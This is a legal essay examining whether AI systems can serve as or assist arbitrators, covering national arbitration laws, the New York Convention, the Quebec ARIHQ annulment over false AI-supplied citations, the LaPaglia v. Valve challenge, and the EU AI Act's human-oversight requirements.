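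Nor do these experiments test whether a model can judge live witnesses. *The AI Arbitrator*, an essay on the American Arbitration Association's website, is only partly right to argue that this is no concern in documents-only cases because there are no live witnesses whose credibility the AI would have to assess. In the drywall dispute, the site manager could state in writing that he never approved the extra work, and the subcontractor could state that the manager had. Somebody would still have to decide whom to believe, without hearing either of them answer questions.

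AI can also help with testimony. In Judicature, a federal judge describes testing generative AI on a trial over a Texas election law. The trial had about 80 witnesses, nearly 1,000 exhibits and more than 5,000 pages of transcripts. The article considers how well AI can find documents and summarise what witnesses said. But an arbitrator cannot tell from an accurate summary alone whether a witness was telling the truth.

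## Whether an arbitrator has to be human

The law might require arbitrators to be human even if software decided disputes more accurately than people. Arbitrus.ai already offers binding decisions without a human arbitrator, and a losing party that refuses to pay could argue that no arbitrator decided the case. *The Robot Arbitrator Can’t Issue Confirmable Awards* (Letters Blogatory, 2025) points out that arbitration works as a system only because states enforce awards. Few well-advised companies would agree to an arbitrator whose rulings no court would enforce.

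### What arbitration laws provide

Some arbitration laws require an arbitrator to be a natural person, meaning a human being rather than a company. Others describe the arbitrator in terms that fit only a human, and the rest do not define "arbitrator".

| Law | Provision | Human arbitrator |
|---|---|---|
| France, Code of Civil Procedure, Article 1450 | Only a natural person with full exercise of their rights may be an arbitrator | Required |
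| Netherlands, Code of Civil Procedure, Article 1023 | Any natural person with legal capacity may be an arbitrator | Required |
| England, Arbitration Act 1996, section 26 | An arbitrator's authority is personal and ends on the arbitrator's death | Implied |
| Brazil, Arbitration Act, Article 13 | Any person with legal capacity whom the parties trust may be an arbitrator | Implied |
| UNCITRAL model law, followed in Singapore | No definition, but a "person" approached as arbitrator must disclose conflicts | Silent |
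| United States, Federal Arbitration Act | No definition | Silent |

Article 1450 also provides that a company named as arbitrator may organise the arbitration but not decide it. This is a domestic rule, and Article 1506 does not include it in its list of domestic rules that also govern international arbitration. Software therefore cannot arbitrate a domestic dispute between two French builders, but the position is less clear in an international case with its seat in Paris.

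Two recent reforms did not allow software to serve as an arbitrator. England amended its Arbitration Act in 2025 but did not change section 26. China's revised Arbitration Law, in force since March 2026, still requires arbitrators to be upright people with qualifications such as eight years' work as a lawyer.

Walters, in *Robots replacing human arbitrators*, compared the laws of places including Australia, India, Japan, Singapore and the United States, and found that they do not clearly provide for a robot arbitrator. Where a law does not clearly forbid one either, the courts will have to decide whether it allows one. American lawyers have argued about this in the most detail.

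### Can American parties name an AI?

Broyde and Mei (2024), in *Don't Kill the Baby! The Case for AI in Arbitration*, argue that the Federal Arbitration Act already lets parties appoint an AI arbitrator. They reason that arbitration is a matter of contract and that courts enforce the unusual procedures parties agree on, so courts should enforce an agreement to use AI as well.

The first step is true but incomplete, because not every agreed way of ending a dispute is arbitration. Parties can promise to do whatever a program decides, but section 2 of the Act covers only agreements to settle a dispute "by arbitration". Under the Act, courts must also turn awards into judgments with almost no review, a privilege that ordinary contracts lack.

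For the second step, Broyde and Mei point to cases decided on documents and to baseball arbitration, where the arbitrator must pick one side's final offer. They also quote a 1994 opinion in which Judge Richard Posner wrote that parties may choose any procedure short of trial by battle or ordeal or, "more doubtfully, by a panel of three monkeys". A person still makes the decision in all these examples. Posner's case was about punitive damages awarded by human arbitrators, so his joke doesn't establish whether software can arbitrate.

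Horton (2024), in *Forced Robot Arbitration*, relies on the words of the Act to reach the opposite conclusion. The Supreme Court usually gives the words of a statute the ordinary meaning they had when Congress passed it, which for this Act was 1925. Legal dictionaries of the time defined arbitration as a decision by one or more "persons", and a person as a human being. Section 5 uses "he or they" for the arbitrators a court appoints when the parties have not chosen any or their choice cannot serve. In 2022 a federal appeals court relied partly on the words "himself or herself" in the Patent Act to hold that an AI cannot be an inventor, although that statute also used the word "individual".

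Horton argues that software falls outside the ordinary meaning of the word, not that the Act is too old to cover it. Courts routinely apply old laws to new inventions. A 1930 statute about motor cars, for example, would cover a Volkswagen.

Section 10, which lists the grounds for annulment, provides a further argument for requiring a human arbitrator. It refers to "partiality or corruption in the arbitrators", and Horton thinks machines are capable of neither. Broyde and Mei use almost the same premise to argue for AI arbitrators. They say that using an AI protects the integrity of the process because it cannot commit misconduct such as refusing to consider evidence.

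The premise is doubtful, because a program can overlook a decisive exhibit or systematically favour companies, whatever one calls this. A court might accept the program's decision as an award and then hold that only a being with a mind can be partial, which would make a biased system harder to challenge than a biased person. Evans (2026), in *The Silicon Arbiter*, suggests that any law permitting AI arbitrators should add malfunction and systematic bias as grounds for annulment.

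Evans agrees with Horton that the Act requires a human. He argues that parties who let an astrologer settle their dispute may be bound by their contract, but that no court would confirm the astrologer's answer as an award. He also relies on *Hall Street*, in which the Supreme Court held that parties cannot add to the grounds for annulment, and reasons that they cannot enlarge the meaning of "arbitrator" either. That does not quite follow, because *Hall Street* prevents parties from giving courts extra powers, whereas the Act leaves the parties largely free to choose their arbitrator.

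Horton's argument also has a gap. Horton accepts that a law firm or an accounting company could be an arbitrator, because federal law in 1925 counted corporations as persons. Fortuna Arbitration, the company behind Arbitrus.ai, could then accept an appointment in its own name and decide the case with its software. A company can be partial or corrupt, so section 10 would fit it. Horton might reply that a person must still contribute something meaningful, as Horton requires of human arbitrators who use AI. But the argument would then rest on human judgement and depend little on the dictionary definition of "person".

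No American court appears to have decided whether an arbitrator has to be human. Horton's reading seems more likely to win, given how the Supreme Court interprets statutes, so a company that relies on an autonomous AI arbitrator takes a serious risk. The AI Arbitrator is safer because a person signs its awards. Evans thinks it is permissible, but he calls review "cosmetic" if the arbitrator lacks the time or information to evaluate the draft. The human arbitrator gets five business days and a small fee, so some reviews could be cosmetic in this sense.

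### Is the result an award under the New York Convention?

The refrigeration dispute raises the same problem across borders. Suppose the manufacturer and the distributor had named an AI system instead of a person, and it ordered the distributor to pay €150,000. The manufacturer would want a Brazilian court to enforce that decision under the New York Convention.

Eidenmueller and Varesis (2020), in *What is an Arbitration?*, examine the functions of arbitration and conclude that the concept does not require human control or even human input. They argue that the Convention can accommodate arbitration run entirely by AI, and they expect countries to compete to attract such arbitrations.

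Much of the Convention's text can be read to cover an automated arbitrator. It does not define "arbitrator". It gives priority to the parties' agreement on how to compose the tribunal, so the distributor would have little ground to object to the system named in its contract. Both sides can receive notice of which system will decide and can upload their arguments. The winner must produce a "duly authenticated" award, which the system's operator could perhaps sign.

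All of this assumes that the output is an award, which Lehmann denies in *The New York Convention's Borderline. Blockchain Arbitration and Artificial Intelligence*. He treats the problems of notice and signature as superficial. His main objection is that adjudication means searching for a just result, which is why a coin toss is not an award even if the parties agreed to it and a witness recorded the result. In his view, a language model does not search for justice either, because it only predicts what arbitrators would have done.

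The comparison with a coin is unconvincing because a good model's decision, unlike a coin toss, depends on what the maintenance logs contain. In the choice-of-law experiment that Eric Posner described, recent models followed the rules more consistently than judges did.

Lehmann is right that models generate text by prediction, but this does not show that their decisions ignore the merits. A historical version of his argument is stronger. The states that signed the Convention in 1958 agreed that their courts would defer to the judgement of people, and a court could hold them only to that agreement, however well the software performs.

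Lehmann thinks a human arbitrator's signature is not enough unless the arbitrator has formed an opinion on the case. He describes a Mexican rental dispute decided by three jurors on Kleros, the online service that uses members of the public. In November 2020 an arbitrator copied their decision into an award, and a court in Jalisco granted enforcement the following May. Lehmann says this circumvented the law. The case is a weak precedent for AI, because people had made the original decision and both parties were Mexican.

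A country that wanted to attract AI arbitrations could pass a law treating AI decisions as awards. If Singapore did so, its courts would presumably refuse to annul the refrigeration award merely because software had made it. The Brazilian court would still decide for itself whether the result was an award and whether enforcing it offended public policy. If it refused enforcement, the manufacturer could sue the distributor for breaking its promise to comply, but that would be an ordinary lawsuit in the distributor's home courts, which the arbitration clause was supposed to avoid.

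### Reasons to insist on a person

Legislatures can change these rules, so it also matters whether there is a good reason to keep them. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, finds that none of the main justifications for a right to a human decision supports it in general. He would usually prefer a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". However, according to *The right to human decision*, many governments, including the African Union, China, the European Union and the United States, have endorsed human review of important automated decisions.

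Huq writes about decisions by the state, such as bail and welfare, and about prediction tools that predate today's language models. He excludes many disputes that now go to trial, and accepts that people may have a legitimate complaint if an algorithm decides questions of causation or values. Arbitrators often decide both kinds of question, so his conclusions do not automatically apply to arbitration.

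One argument for requiring a human arbitrator is that parties have a right to be heard by someone who can understand them. Evans writes that when an AI decides, "there is no hearer present". *Artificial Intelligence in Arbitration*, an article on the American Arbitration Association's website, argues that only people can properly apply ideas such as good faith and equity, though it leaves open the use of AI for simple disputes decided on documents.

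If understanding means responding correctly to the evidence, researchers can test for it by changing an important fact and checking whether the decision changes as it should. If it means conscious experience, no such test will show whether it is present, but it is also unclear how it would make the decision more accurate. A party may still want a conscious listener even if the decision would be no more accurate. Huq doubts that this wish supports a general right, since the law seldom protects participation that has no effect on the outcome.

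Another argument for requiring a human arbitrator is that a model's written explanation may not describe what produced its decision, and a justification written to fit the result is of little use to the losing party. Lehmann replies that human arbitrators also hide their real motives behind legal arguments. He goes too far when he adds that computers are more transparent because their memory is on a chip, since nobody can read a legal reason from billions of numbers. But an institution can rerun a model without one exhibit to test whether it affected the decision, which it cannot do with a person who has already seen the exhibit. Reasons are also not always required, since the model law lets parties waive them.

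Some people think only someone who could be in the parties' position should judge them, because a judge who may one day be a defendant has a personal reason to keep the rules fair. This argument fits the origins of American arbitration quite well. Supporters of the 1925 Act told Congress that merchants, bankers and architects would decide disputes in their own trades, and a merchant who decided one case might be a party to the next. The argument fits less well when a retired judge decides a drywall subcontractor's claim. Parties who value being judged by an equal can choose an arbitrator from their trade, but it is hard to see why parties should not be allowed to give this up.

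Responsibility is a better reason for caution. Evans argues that human arbitrators put their names on their awards and can be held accountable for misconduct, while an AI cannot be held accountable and its developers disclaim liability. The contrast is smaller in practice, because American arbitrators are generally immune from lawsuits over their decisions and courts do not correct their mistakes. A company that operates an AI arbitrator could accept more liability than that by promising to keep records, disclose known faults and compensate parties for a malfunction. If it disclaims all of this, the parties are worse off than with a person, who at least has a reputation to lose.

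The argument from dignity is that a machine treats people as data. Huq replies that appearing before a human can be humiliating too, especially when an official decides the case in a few minutes or dislikes the person. Some people may prefer an impersonal process. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that the public's preference for human decisions may fade. An engineer accused of falsifying a safety report may feel differently from a customer disputing a $60 charge, which is a reason to let each of them choose.

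### Two companies that negotiate the clause

Most of these interests belong to the parties, who can knowingly give them up. Broyde and Mei argue that an AI's lack of empathy does not entitle outsiders to forbid informed adults to choose it. Their argument is persuasive for the refrigeration companies if their lawyers negotiated the clause, both sides tested the system on old disputes, and they agreed on the version and its instructions.

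The companies would also need to plan for a court refusing to enforce the result. They could name a human arbitrator to decide the case from the beginning if that happened, and suspend any time limits for bringing the claim. Without such a clause, the winner might spend two years in litigation and be left with no award and no time to start again.

The companies' consent cannot bind the courts, however. When the manufacturer asks Brazil to seize the distributor's assets, the state may set conditions for its help. It could reasonably require a record of what the system received and a way to challenge bias, even if both companies had waived them.

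### A consumer who clicked "I agree"

Horton expects AI arbitrators to spread first in disputes involving consumers and workers, whose contracts often require arbitration. A 2019 study that Horton cites found arbitration clauses in the consumer contracts of 81% of Fortune 100 companies. These disputes are often simple, and companies have a strong financial reason to automate them.

That reason became stronger when claimants' lawyers began to file thousands of individual arbitrations at once. Providers often require the company to deposit about $1,500 for each claim. JAMS asked Uber for $18 million to handle more than 12,500 claims by drivers. Software could decide the claims for a small fraction of that sum, and the company would then have much less incentive to settle.

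Broyde and Mei expect the consumer to benefit from lower costs. They calculate that an AI could save an individual about $4,625 in a case with a virtual hearing. But their total includes a $500 hearing fee that they say the business pays. Horton and a colleague found that the median claimant in the American Arbitration Association's consumer and employment cases paid nothing. Most of the saving would therefore go to the company.

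A customer who accepts standard terms has not made the informed choice on which Broyde and Mei's argument depends. The company picks the system and may write its instructions. Until a dispute arises, the customer probably doesn't know that an AI will decide it. Evans would not let standard-form clauses count as consent to an AI arbitrator, and suggests excluding some claims altogether, such as workplace discrimination claims.

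Whether states could impose such limits depends on whether the Federal Arbitration Act covers AI arbitration. In *Stranger Disputes*, Szalai concludes that the Act would govern and support AI arbitrators, though he finds existing arbitration clauses troubling. If so, states could do little to protect consumers from AI arbitrators, because the Act overrides state laws that single out arbitration. If Horton is right that AI decisions fall outside the Act, each state could permit, restrict or ban them. Horton prefers this to a national ban because states could learn from one another's experience.

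A ban would also rule out free AI decisions within a day, which might help the many people with small claims who evidently never bring them. AT&T had as many as 165 million customers but faced fewer than 100 arbitrations a year between 2010 and 2019, according to research that Horton cites. The law could preserve the benefit of AI decisions by letting the customer choose the AI after the dispute has arisen, with a human arbitrator available on the same terms. It could go further and make the decision binding only if the customer accepts it. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service already works this way with human decision-makers.

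### Would an appeal to a human be enough?

Huq is sceptical of letting people appeal automated decisions to a human, although this seems to offer both the speed of software and the protection of human review. He is sceptical because a human may also overturn correct decisions, and the people who appeal are not necessarily those who received wrong ones.

Suppose software decides 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. Appeals come from 60 of the 100 parties who wrongly lost and 180 of the 900 who rightly lost. A human hears each appeal afresh and is right 85% of the time. She corrects 51 errors and creates 27, so the total falls from 100 to 76. If 400 of those who rightly lost had appealed, she would have created 60 new errors and the total would have risen to 109. With these figures, allowing appeals reduces errors only if fewer than 340 of the parties who rightly lost bring one.

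The remaining errors may also fall mainly on customers, because a company with a legal department can appeal whenever it loses, while many customers will give up. Letting only customers appeal would correct this imbalance, but Huq points out that some undeserving claimants would then win on appeal. A legislature might accept that result where the company had imposed the AI.

An appeal to a human answers the objections about hearing and responsibility only if the human starts from the parties' submissions and can reach any result. Someone who only checks the software's reasoning is closer to the reviewer of an AI draft. The appeal must also be affordable. A customer with a $60 claim will not pay $2,500 to appeal, and if the company has to pay, its savings shrink with every appeal.

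The human's decision on appeal could be an ordinary award, which would solve the enforcement problem in that case, but the software's decision would still have an uncertain status whenever nobody appealed. The contract could provide that a party who does not appeal within 30 days accepts the result as a settlement. But Lehmann argues that a settlement reached without proper arbitral proceedings is not an award either. If the distributor let the deadline pass and then refused to pay, the manufacturer might still have only a contract to sue on.

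## When an arbitrator's reliance on AI invalidates an award

A court can also annul an award if the parties appointed a human arbitrator but software did too much of the work. In April 2026 a judge in Montreal annulled an award because the arbitrator had relied on legal authorities that did not exist. This appears to be the first annulment of an AI-drafted award, according to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*. A few months earlier, a federal court in California had dismissed a similar challenge without deciding whether the arbitrator had used AI.

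### ARIHQ v. Santé Québec

Centre de Santé Osman runs a residence for adults who need care and provides places to a public health authority in Montreal. It claimed C$1,225,000 for the months before its first resident arrived, when it had places ready but received no payment. The authority confirmed its refusal to pay on November 3, 2021. A national agreement gave Osman, or the association that represents such residences (ARIHQ), 90 days to send a written notice of disagreement. ARIHQ sent one in August 2024.

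The parties chose Michel Jeanniot as arbitrator from a list of ten names. After a half-day hearing on the deadline, he dismissed the claim on August 8, 2025, because the notice was late. Osman and ARIHQ had argued that the deadline unlawfully shortened Quebec's three-year limitation period. Jeanniot answered that parties may agree on a strict deadline, and he cited an article, three court decisions and an earlier arbitration award.

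Osman and ARIHQ asked the Quebec Superior Court to annul the award and showed that the citations were false. The reference numbers of the three court decisions led to unrelated rulings, and the article could not be found. SOQUIJ, Quebec's legal information service, confirmed that the earlier arbitration award did not exist. A real decision with a similar number concerned a 30-day limit in the Labour Code, but Jeanniot's citation concerned a limit set by contract. Justice Martin Sheehan found in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026) that these five were the only authorities supporting Jeanniot's own analysis. The award's other citations were in its summaries of the parties' arguments.

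The health authority objected that nobody could conclude, without an expert, that Jeanniot had used AI. Sheehan replied that a civil case needs proof only on the balance of probabilities, and he thought the false citations were enough.

Jeanniot later gave his side to Global Arbitration Review, a trade publication quoted in Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI*. He said he had written the award himself and then asked a legal AI tool for more authorities, "without any intention of altering the substance of the reasoning." He admitted he had not checked them. The judgment includes no explanation from him.

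### From false citations to delegation

The health authority correctly pointed out that Quebec's Code of Civil Procedure does not list the use of AI as a ground for annulment. Article 648 allows annulment only on the grounds in Article 646, and Article 645 forbids the court to review the merits, so Sheehan could not annul the award just because its legal reasoning was bad. He instead found that the arbitrator's delegation to AI breached the arbitration procedure, a ground in Article 646 that closely matches the fourth ground in the New York Convention.

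He gave several reasons why arbitrators must not delegate their decisions. Parties choose an arbitrator for their expertise and integrity, so they are entitled to that person's decision. Writing out the reasons also matters because people who try to justify a first impression often discover that it was wrong. Article 644 also requires arbitrators to keep their deliberations secret, and Quebec's Court of Appeal has held that they therefore may not discuss the decision with outsiders while deliberating.

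Sheehan also cited the maxim "he who decides must hear". It is part of the right to be heard, because presenting a case to one person achieves little if another decides it. A program that read a transcript of the whole hearing might know enough to decide, but Osman's lawyers had spent half a day trying to persuade Jeanniot and were entitled to have him weigh what they said. Osman and ARIHQ had withdrawn a separate complaint that they had not been heard, so the maxim served only to support the rule against delegation.

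The judgment is weakest where it infers delegation from the false citations. The citations prove that Jeanniot did not check his sources and make it likely that software supplied them, but they are weaker evidence that software decided the case. If his account is true, he reached the decision himself and added the citations afterwards. Sheehan concluded that Jeanniot had delegated his authority and "abdicated his role of reviewing the outcome". The second finding is easier to defend, because an arbitrator who adopts legal support he has never read has skipped part of his job, whether he or the software reached the result.

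The judgment allows arbitrators to use research assistants, clerks and translators, consult colleagues, and refer to notes prepared by the lawyers, as long as they remain responsible for the reasons. Sheehan saw nothing inherently wrong with a reliable AI tool. He expected some awards to survive despite false references, for example if the arbitrator had used AI very little or on a less important issue. He also distinguished decisions by Canadian immigration officers who used Chinook, a spreadsheet tool that displays applicants' files. The Federal Court had upheld those decisions because the evidence showed that an officer had made them.

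Osman did not win its money. Sheehan ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days, who may also find that the notice came too late. Neither side seems to have appealed. *When AI Hallucinates the Law* (Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux, 2026) mentions no appeal in its summary of July 3.

### Would the result have been the same?

Under the Quebec test, a court weighs the seriousness of the breach, its effect on the integrity of the procedure and its effect on the award. The first two were fairly easy to judge in ARIHQ because every authority the arbitrator relied on in his analysis was false and he had checked none of them. The effect on the award is much less certain.

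Osman and ARIHQ had also argued that the award violated public policy because the deadline was unlawful. Sheehan rejected this argument, partly because the Court of Appeal had already upheld a 120-day notice requirement in a construction contract. That decision was real, so a careful arbitrator could have cited it and dismissed the claim for the same reason Jeanniot did.

Sheehan nevertheless concluded that the breach had probably had a significant effect on the outcome, because a party could reasonably think that closer checking would have made Jeanniot reconsider. This view has some support, since another arbitrator had apparently reached a different result on the same issue. Sheehan also disagreed with Jeanniot's theory that parties can create a forfeiture by contract, because in Quebec only legislation can create one. Checking the sources might have exposed that mistake, but Jeanniot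 might then have reached the same result through better reasoning.

Courts elsewhere could require stronger proof. According to Wolters Kluwer, most courts applying the equivalent ground in the New York Convention require a substantial defect or a causal link to the award. Some require the losing party to show that the outcome would have been different. In England, a party must show "substantial injustice", meaning that the tribunal might well have decided differently without the irregularity. Mayer Brown expects that an English challenge could fail if the result would have been the same. Osman might have lost under the strictest of these tests.

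It also matters who introduced the false authority. If it came from the winning side's brief, an English court may hold that the loser should have found the problem during the arbitration, since looking up a citation takes minutes, and has therefore lost the right to object. That reasoning does not apply when the arbitrator adds the authority to the award without telling anyone.

### LaPaglia v. Valve

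John LaPaglia bought computer games through Steam, Valve's online store. He claimed about $3,267 in damages, arguing that Valve had broken competition law and made him pay too much. The arbitrator, Michael Saydah, heard his case together with those of 22 other customers and rejected his claims in January 2025.

LaPaglia (2025), in *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award*, gave a federal court in California three reasons to vacate the award. He said that Saydah had combined the cases without his consent, had refused to admit an expert report on Valve's market share, and had "outsourced his adjudicative role" to AI. No false citations supported the third claim, so he had to rely on circumstantial evidence:

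| LaPaglia's evidence | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|
| The 29-page award came 15 days after the last brief, over the holidays, in a case with a 2,000-page transcript | Two pages a day is manageable, and Saydah could have started drafting earlier |
| Saydah wanted to finish before a trip to the Galápagos | Arbitrators can hurry without using AI |
| Saydah said he had used ChatGPT to write an article about an aviation club | A club article is not an award |
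| The award contained uncited statements about the games industry that were not in the record | Saydah may have known these things or looked them up |
| ChatGPT concluded that one paragraph was probably AI-written | ChatGPT cannot reliably recognise AI writing |

The uncited statements are the best evidence. One was that the gaming platform Roblox had innovated with "more mature content like horror elements". LaPaglia called this untrue and unsupported. Whether or not it was true, neither side had a chance to respond to it, which would be a problem even if Saydah had written every word himself.

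Valve replied that an 1853 case on delegation did not contain the words that LaPaglia's petition quoted from it. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, traced the words to an annotation reproduced on the website of a legal AI company.

LaPaglia's most useful precedent was a 2016 decision in which a federal appeals court vacated an award because an unqualified impostor had sat on the panel and there was no way to determine whether he had influenced the other arbitrators. If courts applied that reasoning to AI, a losing party would not have to prove that the software had changed the result. But LaPaglia still had to prove that Saydah had used AI for the award, whereas the impostor's presence on the panel was established.

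The court did not rule on these arguments. In *LaPaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025), Judge Ruth Bermudez Montenegro of the US District Court for the Southern District of California dismissed the petition on December 9 for lack of jurisdiction. The Federal Arbitration Act does not by itself give federal courts jurisdiction over such petitions, so LaPaglia needed an issue of federal law in the petition itself, or a dispute worth more than $75,000 between citizens of different states. The award was for zero dollars, and he had sought at most about $9,800 in damages. He argued that his lawyers' fees would exceed the threshold, but the judge held that she could consider only the petition, not the original dispute.

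Valve told the judge that a Washington state court had confirmed the award in June 2025. Her order does not record whether that court considered the AI claim. Most consumer claims are small, so state courts will probably decide many future challenges, and they may disagree with one another.

### Three ways to draft the same award

Suppose the arbitrator in the refrigeration dispute orders the distributor to pay €150,000, and she used AI in one of three ways.

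In the first version, she writes the award herself and asks a program to correct her English. This should be safe under the Quebec judgment as long as she reads the result. She needs to check it because a program that changes "the distributor could have reported the faults" to "the distributor should have reported the faults" has changed a finding. She should also choose the tool carefully, because services treat data differently and pasting a draft award into the wrong one could breach the secrecy of deliberations. Sheehan overgeneralized in warning that text entered into an AI tool joins its database and may reach other users.

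In the second version, the program drafts the award and she checks every source. Wolters Kluwer suggests that an award would not fail merely because AI drafted it if the arbitrator verified the authorities. But Sheehan also wrote that the chosen arbitrator should draft the decision and not delegate that task to third parties. Checking sources does not reconcile these positions, because an arbitrator can confirm that every quotation is accurate without considering who should win.

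The order in which an arbitrator works therefore matters. A Mondaq article on misuse of AI by arbitrators suggests that she is in a stronger position if she reaches her findings first and uses AI only to write them up. She could note her decision on each issue, with the evidence for it, before the program drafts anything. That would also preserve some of the benefit of writing reasons.

In the third version, the program decides the case and writes accurate reasons, and the arbitrator signs them unread. This is the clearest delegation of the three, because no one the parties appointed decided the case. Mayer Brown expects that a French court could annul such an award because the arbitrator had failed to carry out her mandate. The firm also relies on the French rule that arbitrators must be natural persons, but that rule may not apply to an international case like this one.

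Yet the third award is the hardest to attack. Its citations are real and its reasons follow from the evidence, so the distributor has nothing to show the court. Even if the arbitrator confessed, the distributor might fail a strict test of causation, because an arbitrator who had done the work might have reached the same result. The present approach therefore catches careless arbitrators more easily than those who delegate everything. Jeanniot's award was annulled even though, if his account is accurate, he delegated much less than she did.

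### The problem of proof

Software that claims to detect AI writing would not solve this. Suppose a detector correctly flags 90% of AI-written awards and wrongly flags 5% of the others, and one award in 20 is AI-written. Of 1,000 awards, it would flag 45 of the 50 written by AI and about 48 of the remaining 950. A flagged award would be slightly more likely to be written by a human than by AI, so the flag alone would not meet even the civil standard of proof. A detector also cannot distinguish an arbitrator who let a program decide the case from one who decided it herself and had a program write up her notes.

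Better evidence would come from her prompts, her drafts and records of when she opened the exhibits, but these may reveal her deliberations, which the law keeps secret. This secrecy makes it hard to find out whether she consulted outsiders, which it also forbids.

One could argue that an arbitrator's conversation with a chatbot is not protected, because a program is not a member of the tribunal. That seems right for a prompt such as "decide this case", but less convincing if the arbitrator typed in her doubts about a witness and asked for help putting them in order. The Quebec court did not have to settle this, because the false citations were in the award itself, where anyone could check them.

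### Disclosure, records and consent

The least burdensome safeguard would be for arbitrators to send the parties any authority that neither side has cited and allow a few days for comments. This would reveal little about the deliberations. In ARIHQ, the lawyers would probably have found the five false references before the award was made. If the arbitrator in LaPaglia's case had done the same with facts, LaPaglia could have objected to the statement about Roblox. This safeguard would not prevent an arbitrator from merely signing an accurate AI draft.

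Early disclosure of AI use would help a court decide whether an arbitrator's reliance on it invalidates an award. Mayer Brown recommends that parties discuss AI at the start of each case, because the technology may have changed since they wrote the arbitration clause. They could agree in a procedural order that the arbitrator may use AI to prepare chronologies and edit language but must reach her findings before the AI drafts any reasons. A court could then compare what she did with the agreed procedure, and a party that knew of her AI use and stayed silent would probably lose the right to object.

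The remedies also depend on whether the award has been issued. As Mondaq explains, several sets of American Arbitration Association rules allow a party to seek an arbitrator's disqualification before the award for failing to perform her duties diligently. After the award, a party has little choice but to go to court. Under the association's standards for AI, arbitrators should verify AI output, but it is not clear from the standards how a party would prove a breach or what the remedy would be.

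When arbitrators disclose that they used AI, they give the losing side material for a challenge. An arbitrator who admits using it to summarise the maintenance logs may face a demand for every prompt, which an arbitrator who stays silent avoids. If courts treat each admission as suspicious, arbitrators will learn not to disclose their use of AI.

Keeping records without automatically disclosing them could reduce this risk. The arbitrator could deposit a log of her AI use with the institution, and a judge could inspect it privately if the award itself contained a specific reason for concern. A false citation would qualify, and an unexplained fact from outside the record might, but the arbitrator's holiday plans would not. The log would not include her use of a chatbot on her own phone, so it would mainly protect honest arbitrators.

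Blake (2026), in *Don’t use artificial intelligence in reasons for decision*, would keep AI out of the reasons entirely. A ban would be easier to state than a rule that allows AI for drafting but not for deciding. It would be no easier to enforce, because an arbitrator who carefully hid her use of AI would leave no more evidence than she does now.

If the parties have agreed to an AI draft, as they do with the AI Arbitrator, having AI write the draft does not depart from their procedure. But if the human reviewer signs the draft without reading it, the losing party still has the same complaint and the same difficulty proving it.

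## What laws and professional rules require of human oversight

Courts consider an arbitrator's use of AI only after she has issued the award, and only if the losing side complains. Regulators and arbitration bodies have tried to act earlier by requiring people to oversee the software. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, has the most detailed rules. It treats AI systems much as older laws treat machinery. A company may sell a system that could do serious harm, but it must first test it, document it and design it so that people can control it.

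### Which tools the AI Act covers

Apart from its bans, the Act's strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, most of which it identifies through a list of purposes in Annex III. Point 8(a) of the list covers systems that assist courts in "researching and interpreting facts and the law and in applying the law" to a case, as well as systems used "in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution". Recital 61, part of the Act's preamble, adds that the outcome of the alternative dispute resolution must have legal effects for the parties, a condition that arbitral awards meet but mediators' proposals usually do not.

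The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) expressly include arbitration and interpret point 8(a) broadly. Taken literally, the point covers only software that both researches a case and applies the law to it, but the Commission treats either task as enough, even if the software does not recommend a result. The Commission published the draft in May 2026 and appears not to have finished it by December. Even the final version will not bind the courts, as the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledge.

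The Commission's examples concern judges, but it considers them a guide for arbitration too:

| What the tool does | Classification in the draft |
|---|---|
| Drafts a decision or its reasons | High-risk |
| Analyses the facts, picks precedents and suggests how they apply | High-risk |
| Builds a chronology from the evidence without evaluating it | Not covered |
| Transcribes a hearing | Not covered |
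| Improves the style of a finished decision | Exempt |
| Checks a human's draft for factual questions it has missed | Exempt, if it does not suggest answers |

Software that checks an award for gaps after the arbitrator has written it is therefore exempt, but software that drafts the award for the arbitrator to check is high-risk.

A drafting system stays on the list even if a human reviews its work, because the classification depends on the system's purpose. The Commission would also assess connected programs as a single system if their joint output influences the decision. The AI Arbitrator's descriptions of exhibits might be harmless on their own, but they are used in a draft award, so the same rules would probably apply to them.

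It is less clear whether point 8(a) covers an autonomous AI arbitrator, because the point refers to systems that "assist" a decision-maker and Arbitrus.ai is supposed to replace one. A court would probably not exempt the riskier product for that reason, and could hold that the software assists the company running the arbitration. Recital 61, in the text that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, states that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". But that sentence is about judges, and a recital only helps to interpret the binding articles.

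The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026. An amending regulation, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed this to December 2, 2027, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). The technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were late, and only one was available by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to expect another extension, since the new date does not depend on the standards.

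Systems in service before December 2027 come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. If the American Arbitration Association offered the AI Arbitrator in Europe before that date, it is unclear whether a later switch to a new language model would count as a significant design change and end the exemption.

### What the overseer must be able to do

Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider of a high-risk system must enable the people who oversee it, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

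1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
2. remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output;
3. interpret the output correctly;
4. decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

The fourth is easy for the arbitrator in the drywall dispute, since she can already rewrite the AI Arbitrator's draft. The fifth matters little because the award has no effect until she signs it.

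The first requirement would be harder to satisfy. The platform's terms contain a general warning about errors, which would apply to any language model. To understand this system's limitations, she would need to know, for example, how often its drafts omit an issue that a party raised. Article 14 does not expressly require the provider to give her that figure, but she probably could not meet the requirement without something like it.

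Article 14 gives the overseer powers without requiring her to use them in each case. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where it generally forbids anyone to act on a match until two competent people have separately verified it. It has no similar rule requiring an arbitrator to read the exhibits before signing an AI-drafted award.

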